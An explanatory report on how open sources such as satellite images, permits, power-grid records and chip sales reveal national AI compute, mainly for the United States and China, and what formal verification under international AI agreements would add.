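# What open sources reveal about national standing in AI, and what formal verification would add

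## What is a country's standing in AI, and which parts of it could be secret?

A country's standing in artificial intelligence (AI) is how its capacity to build and use advanced AI systems compares with that of its rivals. Companies train these systems, called models, by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips. Using a finished model to answer questions takes more calculations. "Compute" means both the calculations and the chips' capacity to carry them out. Most of the chips sit in data centers, thousands to a site. The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI development, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Most of the public evidence about national standing concerns these two countries.

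Governments want to know where they stand in AI for the usual commercial and military reasons. Another reason has come up as researchers design international agreements to limit or monitor the most powerful AI. The parties to such an agreement would need to check on one another, and a state that lets a rival check may reveal more than it meant to. How much it reveals depends on what the rival can already see, which varies a great deal from one part of a country's standing to another.

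### The five parts of standing

The first part is the stock of AI chips. Chips differ widely in power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a chip that the American company Nvidia sold widely in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common in AI) by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

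A chip's H100e value does not show how well it performs a particular task. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count meant to cover China's chips from every source, includes about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. These amount to only about 224,000 H100e, yet the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because it has so much memory bandwidth.

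Suppliers have the most exact knowledge of the chip stock. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the other designers know what they shipped, but they do not consistently publish it, so Epoch AI estimates the stock from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. In most of its 90% intervals (ranges that the estimator believes have a 90% chance of containing the true value), the upper end is about twice the lower. A supplier's records also cover only the buyers it knows about. When a smuggler moves chips on to China, the supplier's books still show a sale somewhere else. Probably no single party has an exact count of the chips that arrived, and the Chinese government may well lack one too.

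What the chips are used for is a separate part of standing, because the owner of a chip, the country it sits in and the company using it can all be different. Most developers of leading models do not own the chips they train and run them on, as Epoch AI notes in documenting its data on chip ownership. The group keeps a second dataset, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), to estimate how much compute each leading developer actually uses. For countries the distinction can move the answer by half. ChinaTalk puts China's compute at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about 14% of the world total. But roughly a million of those H100e stand in data centers abroad, and Chinese firms reach them over the internet. Without them the share falls to about 9%, close to the 10% or so of world compute that Epoch AI finds has ended up inside China since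 2022. (The American share is 72%.)

Companies hold most of the secrets here. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. States hold some secrets too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from the history of arms control, points out that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

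The capability of a country's released models is the least secret part of its standing in AI. A rival can buy access to most of them and test them on any problems it chooses. It can also download open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and test them on its own machines. Developers may still keep secret how they made the models.

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. While the model is unreleased, only the developer knows in detail how capable it is, unless the developer tells its government or the government finds out. Even a brief disclosure can reveal a lot. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, warns that the results of such tests often track a model's overall ability. It therefore suggests that developers could report only when a model passes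 certain thresholds, and set those thresholds high.

The last part is research know-how, which is the methods, code and practical experience that let one team get a better model than another from the same chips. Researchers carry much of it in their heads, and their employers guard the rest. Satellites can detect little of it. Data centers and chips are the only input to AI with a notable physical footprint, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and research needs relatively few chips. Know-how gets out when researchers publish or change jobs.

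No agreed formula combines the five into a single rank, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. Governments also own very little of this, which matters for any negotiation. In the nuclear arms talks of the Cold War, the negotiating states owned the weapons. With AI, as Daley observes, states would make the commitment, but laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers and several agencies would carry much of it out, each with its own secrets and incentives. A government could therefore end up promising to disclose facts it does not have.

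### Three ways of finding out

Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from material that anyone can lawfully obtain. A house buyer does it when she checks street photographs, planning applications and past sale prices before a viewing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how analysts do it for AI. They measure a data center's cooling equipment in satellite images, check the result against permits and company statements, and work out how much computing power the site can hold. Analysts also use this method in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* credits a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power, the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads.

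National technical means are a state's own tools for observing another state without its cooperation, such as spy satellites and the interception of signals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to five methods for AI: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Private analysts can do some of this too, since anyone can buy satellite images and many customs records. But a state can add information they lack, such as electricity grid data obtained by espionage or a bank's report of a suspicious payment.

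Formal verification consists of checks that the parties to an agreement accept to show that they are complying, much as a restaurant owner accepts health inspections as a condition of her license. For AI, the checks might include declarations of large training runs, inspections of data centers, and monitoring devices attached to chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" more broadly, for any process by which states assess each other's compliance, including satellites and spies. Formal verification is only the part that needs both sides' participation, which the paper calls "cooperative".

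A health inspector who checks the temperature of a restaurant's refrigerator may also see its recipes. Similarly, an inspector verifying an AI agreement may learn more than whether a country is complying. This extra knowledge is collateral information, and the dispute over AI agreements is largely about how much of it inspectors would gain and what a rival would do with it.

### What governments know beyond the public record

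A government can read every public estimate and add its classified sources, so public estimates set a lower bound on how much rival governments know. For example, one newsletter published an estimate of 2.8 million H100e. American intelligence should be able to produce an estimate at least as good, which could be higher or lower than 2.8 million.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that public information already ties 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands without a named company, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Classified sources would add most about chips like these.

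Outsiders cannot easily tell how far above the lower bound governments stand. Harack and colleagues think that a state watching on its own can make out the "broad shape" of a rival's investments in compute and power, and that intelligence operations may yield much more sensitive facts. They doubt that spying could give reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival computes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence as one of six ways to check compliance and rates its effectiveness as unclear. ChinaTalk's analysts say only that they hope Washington secretly maintains a credible figure for China's compute.

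A government can also have good evidence and misread it, distrust it, or find it useful to distrust it. An official who treated China's H20 chips as worth exactly their H100e figure would have the right count but the wrong idea of how many users those chips could serve. In the long argument over a ban on nuclear tests, opponents and supporters both knew that a tester could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. In Daley's account, opponents stressed the assumptions most favorable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be to carry out. Early in 1963, Moscow was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology.

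### The objection and the reply

The debate over formal verification starts with the objection that it could show rivals who is ahead, and so intensify the race it was meant to calm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* contains an early version of this objection, applied to companies, in which competing developers could learn from each other's test results that they are falling behind and decide to sacrifice safety to catch up. The paper cites a formal model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, in which knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the circumstances.

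Daley's version concerns states. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training job itself. It could then learn how quickly the other state can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its work.

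Disclosing information about a country's AI could cause two different harms. A rival could learn its relative position and race harder, or it could learn something it can exploit directly, such as a weak point to attack or a method to copy. The second harm could be reason enough to refuse inspectors even if everyone already knew who was ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to build superintelligence defeats itself, addresses this second harm when it says that a state might put up with an arms race rather than accept checks that threaten to expose security-relevant information. It also predicts that modest precautions could keep the leak small, such as housing the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI.

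The usual reply to the objection deals with the first harm. It holds that secrecy about standing is already lost, and it runs as follows:

1. Rivals can already infer a country's standing in AI from open sources and their own intelligence.
2. Formal verification would add little to what they can infer.
3. So the objection is weak, because checks that tell rivals little they did not know can do little to intensify a race.

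A proposed national strategy already relies on something like premise 1. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. For this to work, each power must be able to detect such a bid in time. The paper lists transparency into data centers among the measures to keep the arrangement stable.

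Each kind of public evidence gives a separate test of premise 1. The first test is in "How is a data center's computing power estimated from satellite images?", and the sections after it cover power records and site surveys, chip sales and smuggling, released models, and researchers' movements and publications. "How accurate have outside estimates of a rival's strength been?" tests the same premise against past cases. "What would formal verification reveal that rivals cannot already infer?" addresses premise 2, and "How far would verified chip counts change the estimates?" quantifies it for the chip stock.

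The step from premise 2 to the conclusion in 3 assumes that a small gain in knowledge changes what a state does only slightly. The question "Would better knowledge of who is ahead change how rivals behave?" tests that assumption. Since standing has five parts, the reply could also hold for the chip stock and fail for unreleased models, so "Is secrecy about national standing already lost?" may not have a single answer.

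## How is a data center's computing power estimated from satellite images?

Analysts can estimate a data center's computing power from its cooling equipment, which satellite images usually show even though the chips are hidden inside. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a modern AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment sits around the building or on the roof. Analysts use the size of this equipment to estimate how much power the computers can draw, then use that figure and the type of chip to estimate the site's compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes each step. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained that outsiders often have little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a good clue to it.

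### Finding and recognizing a site

The analysts first learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, which often give only a city or county as the location. They learned this way that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, where the buildings matched the design of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

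Without a lead the search is much harder. The image analyst who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 guide to reading such images, thinks it may not be feasible to pick out data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. (The analyst had earlier worked on Epoch AI's own satellite data, so the guide is only partly an outside view.)

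Once they have a candidate building, the analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. Cooling units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, look like rectangular boxes without fans and stand in rows beside the building. The substation converts grid power to a voltage the site can use. In the United States it looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China a plain building often covers it, and the only visible sign of it is the cables coming out. If a building is large enough to be a data center but has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, it is probably a warehouse.

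Most of these features are recognizable in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground. Counting the small fans on some cooling units requires a resolution of 30 centimeters or better. Commercial suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus sell images this sharp. A single image can cost several thousand dollars, which is a burden for a researcher but not for a government.

### Dating the construction

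Large data centers open in stages over months or years, so an estimate of a site's compute has to state the date it applies to. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten meters per pixel, which is sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Sharper images show when the cooling units arrive and the construction vehicles leave.

Companies' own announcements are less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists followed a data center that Khazna was developing in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that workers had not yet finished laying the foundations. What look like the steel structures were only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first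 phase to December 2026.

Images can also suggest too early a start date, because a building may look finished weeks before its computers are running. Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight buildings in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four of the buildings as operating, with about half a million H100e. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts (MW) were operational, which is about what two buildings use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a running record of the site, now lists the other two of those four as starting up in late May. The April estimate was therefore about twice the true figure, even though the fans had been counted correctly.

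To avoid this kind of error, the analysts look for signs that people and machines are at work inside. Neatly parked cars suggest that staff have replaced builders. The analysts sometimes also use video and thermal images from drones. But for Abilene, the best evidence on dates has come from Oracle's statements.

### From cooling units to power

The next step is to identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure them. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant and looks from above like a box with many small fans. (Those at Abilene have 24 each.) A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water, and has a few large fans. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. These relate the heat a unit can remove to things an analyst can measure from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter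 and the floor space of the unit. The estimate of IT power is then:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units) ÷ cooling overhead

Capacity per cooling unit is the heat, in megawatts, that one unit can remove. The cooling overhead is a number somewhat above 1. The units also have to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, and dividing by the overhead takes that heat out of the total. A second formula gives the power capacity of the whole site:

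Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the power a whole data center uses to the power its computers use, normally averaged over time. Peak PUE is the ratio of their power capacities, and it is slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless they have better information, the analysts assume 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

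Companies do not always make clear whether they are reporting IT power or total facility power, and confusing the two can produce an error as large as any in the cooling model. Vantage, which is building a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Epoch AI converts this to about 2 GW for the facility, because Texas summers are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling.

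Judging by the manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the cooling model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases its analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, and their estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases they compared the model's predictions with a different figure, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW means between about 71 and 140 MW.

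These figures probably make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. The analysts reduced the largest error partly by tuning the model to the same reference cases. Those cases are also all sites about which some information had been disclosed. Owners who disclose nothing may build differently, and outsiders would have no figure to check the estimate against.

### From power to chips and H100e

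Sometimes a company reveals which chips it has installed and how many, and then the analysts can skip the cooling model. More often they have to infer the type from the owner and the date. They look up which chips the owner was buying and assume that about three months pass between sale and use. For a Google building that opened in early 2026 they assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPUv6e and TPUv7. For a Microsoft building from the second quarter of 2025 they assume Nvidia's B200. The number of chips follows:

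Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power of one AI chip by itself, and manufacturers usually publish it. Server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for the remaining IT equipment in the building. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, the analysts multiply chip power by 1.74, a value they take from an Nvidia server, to cover both overheads.

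Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, disclosed that each building there holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, or roughly 2,060 watts per chip, including the chip's share of the other IT equipment. Dividing by 1.74 to remove that share leaves about 1,180 watts for the chip alone.

The last step is the familiar conversion to H100e, with the H100's 8-bit speed as the divisor:

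H100e = (chip quantity × operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Nvidia's data sheet gives twice this speed because it assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some calculations in which a number is zero. The analysts halve the figure because, as far as they know, most large training runs don't use sparsity. By this measure, a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, and one Abilene building holds about 127,000 H100e.

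Misreading a product name can double or halve the estimate of a site's compute. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 chips, so a press report of "50,000 GB200" chips could mean 100,000 B200s, though in Epoch AI's experience it usually means 50,000.

### Checks at Omaha and Abilene

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, allows a check on the cooling model alone. The analysts report that one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and that the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. They compare this with a state permit, which lists a maximum flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute through the towers. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies a capacity of 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1%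 of the model's figure.

But the comparison contains a mistake. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers in two buildings, and the 144,480 gallons are the total for all 14. The seven towers in one building would handle half as much, about 106 MW of heat. Either the 210.5 MW covers both buildings and Epoch AI mislabeled it, or the model overestimated one building by a factor of two.

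Other evidence favors the mislabeling explanation. For a company like Google, the cooling overhead should be a factor of no more than 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling at one building would mean at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building. The backup generators provide another check, because operators often size them to carry the whole site. The NDEE fact sheet lists 67 large diesel generators across the two buildings, which together would burn about 506 MW of fuel at full load. Diesel generators convert somewhat less than 40% of fuel energy into electricity, so these could supply 180 to 200 MW, or 90 to 100 MW per building. A building with 79 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 needs about 95 MW. So the cooling model probably did pass its test at Omaha, but on 14 towers rather than seven.

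Permits are easier to use once an analyst has the address, partly because they may not be in the company's own name. The fact sheet names Westwood Solutions LLC, not Google. Permits can also reveal a company's plans before there is anything to photograph. In May 2026, images of Omaha showed cleared but empty land where Epoch AI expects a fourth and a fifth building. In July, the regulator, by then renamed the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, gave public notice in *Westwood Solutions LLC* of a permit for 24 more cooling towers and 76 more large generators. At seven towers per building, 24 would be enough for three buildings, though some may be for the site's third building, which was almost complete. Plans can also change. OpenAI meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then moved the extra capacity elsewhere.

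For one building at Abilene, the analysts could compare six sources for total facility power, some of them direct reports and others based on the cooling model or the number of chips. The estimates run from 139 to 190 MW, so the highest is 37% above the lowest. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy. In September 2026 Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. That is exactly 103 MW each, the IT power that Epoch AI was already using. But Epoch AI's figure originally came from Crusoe, so the match shows that Oracle and Crusoe agree and is little evidence of how well the cooling model would have done alone.

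### Where the cooling misleads

The worst error that Epoch AI reports came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW. Evaporating water carries away a lot of heat, so the model for towers assumes far more cooling per fan than a fan that only moves air can provide. The analysts noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might have missed it if the figure had been too high but still plausible.

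The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans on the outside to measure. Each building can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The analysts expect this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. Water-cooled chillers can also be hard to measure from satellite images, since operators generally keep them indoors.

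Substations and generators can help analysts estimate power capacity when the cooling equipment is hard to assess. The Federation of American Scientists tried this at Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. Images showed a second substation of about the same size, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement. The cooling model was less precise, with estimates ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a published capacity of 300 MW. Permits can also understate the equipment on site. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permission for 15.

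In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking computing power, because analysts can hardly determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from them. The federation's analyst replies that images are good for checking construction and for broad estimates of capacity, but largely concedes the point about chips. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as evidence from images. Epoch AI gets its chip types from sales data and company statements, and without those, an image would support little more than a power estimate.

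### Huawei's Horinger campus

Computing power is harder to estimate for Chinese sites than for American ones, because fewer permits are available and few operators describe their power supply to investors. The most detailed public analysis of a Chinese site is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centers in the country.

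The campus has three zones, West, South and North, full of nearly identical three-story buildings, but their cooling equipment differs. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone has only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no visible cooling at all. Buildings in the South zone have many more of both. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out. That left four buildings that looked complete and had dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West.

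Epoch AI then had to decide which of the four buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have colored "ghosts", which suggest that they are spinning. Imaging satellites typically record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. By August, three of the buildings had shown signs of operation. For the fourth, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement that Huawei had filed around September 23 for acceptance of the completed building. It allowed three months for installing the servers and so estimated that the building would open in late December.

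The estimate then proceeds as follows:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cooling on four buildings | 286 MW of IT power | Satellite images and the cooling model |
| Allow for empty racks | 216 MW | Reported occupancy of about 76% in the Horinger area |
| Leave out the building not yet running | 170 MW | Images and the local announcement |
| Infer the chips | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag |
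| Convert to the common unit | 81,000 H100e | Huawei's statements about the chips' performance |

Dividing the power by the chip count gives about 1,500 watts per chip, including all overheads. Huawei's newer chip, the 910C, performs at about 0.76 H100e, so 105,000 of them provide roughly 80,000 H100e. The older 910Bs provide the small remainder.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They compare it with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, which has about 14 times as much compute. Horinger therefore has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, or between about 3% and 12% across the interval if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would not rival Colossus 2. But the interval is too wide for an American official to determine whether Huawei had added 30,000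 H100e at Horinger since the last agreement.

### Which step adds the most uncertainty

At Horinger, the steps after the power estimate seem to add somewhat more uncertainty than the power estimate itself. This comes from a rough calculation that assumes the errors in the separate steps are independent and multiply together. If a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, then 90% of the time it should be within a factor of about 1.5. But the upper end of Horinger's 90% interval is almost four times the lower end, which is equivalent to a factor of about 2 in each direction. To widen the range from 1.5 to 2, the later steps need an error factor of about 1.7. That is not much larger than 1.5, and the difference could disappear if the cooling model is less accurate for Chinese sites than for the mostly American ones that Epoch AI has studied.

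Part of the later uncertainty comes from not knowing how many racks are empty. The 76% occupancy figure is for the Horinger area, and Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. The same cooling would imply about 107,000 H100e if they were full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

The type of chip can matter much more. Abilene gets about 1,230 H100e from each megawatt of IT power and Horinger about 480, because Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips do far more calculations with the same electricity. An analyst who thought Horinger ran on Blackwells would have estimated its computing power at about 210,000 H100e, well outside the interval. This mistake is unlikely at Horinger, since Huawei owns the site and makes its own chips, but it would be easier to make at a Chinese data center that rents space to several companies or holds smuggled Nvidia chips.

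Even when the chips' manufacturer is certain, their generation may not be. All three finished buildings at Omaha use Google's chips and have the same 79 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's record, but the first is listed at 40,000 H100e and the third, which opened about two years later, at 111,000. If Google has since put newer chips in the first building, its compute may have risen a great deal with no change to the cooling towers. Satellite images show almost no sign of an upgrade that doesn't need more power.

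### Who uses the chips, and for what

Building designs, permits and announcements often identify the owner of a data center. The user is harder to identify, because the rental agreements for particular sites are often secret. The public knows that OpenAI uses Abilene because the companies announced it. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha but marks this as speculative. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many users and purposes. They have some evidence that much of the site is for AI, but that evidence comes from Huawei's documents, which describe servers that are primarily for training and running large models.

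Images give only a weak indication of how hard the chips are working. A turning fan shows that a building is in operation, but analysts cannot read the fan's speed, so the Federation of American Scientists treats estimates from cooling as approximate capacities rather than measures of energy use. Heat-sensing satellites could help a rival tell a busy data center from an idle one. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 meters across, which might be sharp enough to show waste heat from individual buildings. But a thermal image would not reveal whether a data center was training a secret model or answering customers' questions, because both turn electricity into heat.

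## How much of a country's AI capacity do power records and site surveys find?

Analysts can add up individual sites to get a national total only if they also know how much they have missed. Epoch AI's survey, the most detailed one open to the public, covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, so the survey reveals far more about the United States than about China.

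### How Epoch AI estimates what it has missed

Nobody has a complete list of the world's data centers, so Epoch AI compares the sites it has found with chip sales:

Coverage = compute operating at the surveyed sites ÷ compute of all AI chips sold and installed worldwide

According to Cottier (2026) in *Largest AI Data Center*, the surveyed sites had 5.2 million H100e in operation on March 31, 2026. That was 26% of the 20.2 million H100e that suppliers had sold by the end of 2025. The sales figure stops three months earlier to allow for the lag between sale and use. Without that allowance, chips still in transit would appear to be in data centers that the survey missed. Three months is only a rough average. Suppliers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers and ships them on (Epoch AI, *FAQ*).

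Coverage has risen quickly. *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covered 10% to 20% of world capacity in March 2025. That November, Epoch AI started its present survey with 13 American sites, which held 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100e, or about 17%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September 2026, and the survey had grown to 99 sites by the end of November. Coverage rose mainly because Epoch AI looked at more sites. New construction alone can't explain the rise, since new chips add to world sales as well as to the surveyed sites. The survey gives priority to the largest sites and leaves out most that opened before 2024, so much of the compute it has not covered may be easy to find.

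The 90% interval is wide. The compute that Epoch AI has not located would be about a quarter as large as the compute it has located if true coverage is 79%, and more than twice as large if true coverage is 30%. Errors in the estimates for individual sites probably add little to the width of the interval. For most sites, Cottier expects the compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80% of the time. If those errors were independent, they would largely cancel, and the estimated total for 99 sites would probably be within about 10% of the true total.

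The larger errors are those in the sales total and those that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong assumption about which chips a company installs. The two halves of the calculation also share some inputs. Epoch AI uses data on chip purchases to infer which chips most sites contain, and in a few cases, such as xAI's Colossus, it uses a data center's capacity to estimate how many chips the owner bought.

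Coverage is 46% worldwide, but it varies by country and is much lower for China. Only three of the 86 sites in the September survey were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses Epoch AI's data, describes this as a limit of what open sources can verify. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei data center in China had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. With Huawei's Horinger campus, the total is about 210,000, or roughly 12% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. A few more sites would raise that share, but it would remain far below 46%.

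### Power records in the United States

A large data center needs more electricity than a utility can supply without planning, so it often appears in power records long before it has any chips. In the United States, developers ask the grid operator or the local utility for a connection. They also need air quality permits for diesel backup generators and for any gas turbines they plan to use to generate their own power. Epoch AI finds that turbine permit applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Tax-break agreements with local governments can include similar details.

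Texas shows how far these records can be from a count of working computers. By mid-2026, large users had asked to connect more than 438 gigawatts (GW) to the state's main grid, according to its operator, ERCOT (2026). Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers. The highest demand the grid has ever served is about 85.5 GW.

| Stage of connection in Texas | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | More than 438 GW | Mid-2026 |
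| Requested, with technical studies submitted | Less than 138 GW | Mid-2026 |
| Approved to switch on | 9.0 GW | March 2026 |
| Observed operating | 3.9 GW | March 2026 |

The second row is based on a presentation to ERCOT's board, described in New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. More than 300 GW of the requests had no studies yet, and some had no confirmed place to connect. The last two rows come from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides.

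A company could join the queue just by filling out an information form, the Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Some companies appear to apply at several places for a data center they will build only once, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Other requests may be serious but stuck in a backlog. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and then almost doubled by mid-2026. A rival that read this as growth in American computing would be badly wrong. ERCOT is now evaluating proposals in groups, starting with data centers that have already secured land and financing, so its records should become more informative.

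Approved connections are much better evidence than requests, but in March less than half of the approved power was in use. One reason is that a campus may get approval for its full size and then open one building at a time. Another is that data centers seldom run at full power. Epoch AI estimates that they use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because chips sometimes sit idle and operators take equipment offline for maintenance.

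Some of the load has nothing to do with AI. ERCOT's queue includes cryptocurrency miners and factories along with data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW, some as large as 500 MW. Cryptocurrency mines and data centers both use electricity around the clock at a nearly constant rate, so they can look alike in a utility's records.

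A power contract limits what a site can draw from the grid but does not show how much computing takes place there. A site with its own power plant can also use more power than the contract allows. American developers are installing gas turbines to get around shortages of grid power. A utility's records would not include that supply, but air permits would usually reveal it.

Turbine orders are another clue, and a stronger one than a request to connect to the grid, because the buyer has to commit money. But a planned gas plant may never run. Energy Central reports that developers have withdrawn about 35% of the gas projects proposed to a Texas state fund, citing turbine shortages among their reasons.

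Even in the United States, which has the best public records, analysts can disagree widely about how much data center capacity is already under construction. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that developers would open about 12 GW of American data centers in 2026 and that only about 5 GW of this was under construction. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers, replied that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, based on its analysis of satellite images.

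### Converting megawatts into H100e

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares American and Chinese equipment in a hypothetical 400 MW data center. The first three steps below come from its figures, and the last two come from the chips' known performance.

1. About 90% of the power, or 360 MW, goes to computing hardware. Cooling, lighting and other needs take the rest.
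2. Ordinary processors and storage use 48 MW of this, which leaves 312 MW for the AI systems.
3. That is enough for 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks or for 520 of Huawei's CM384 systems.
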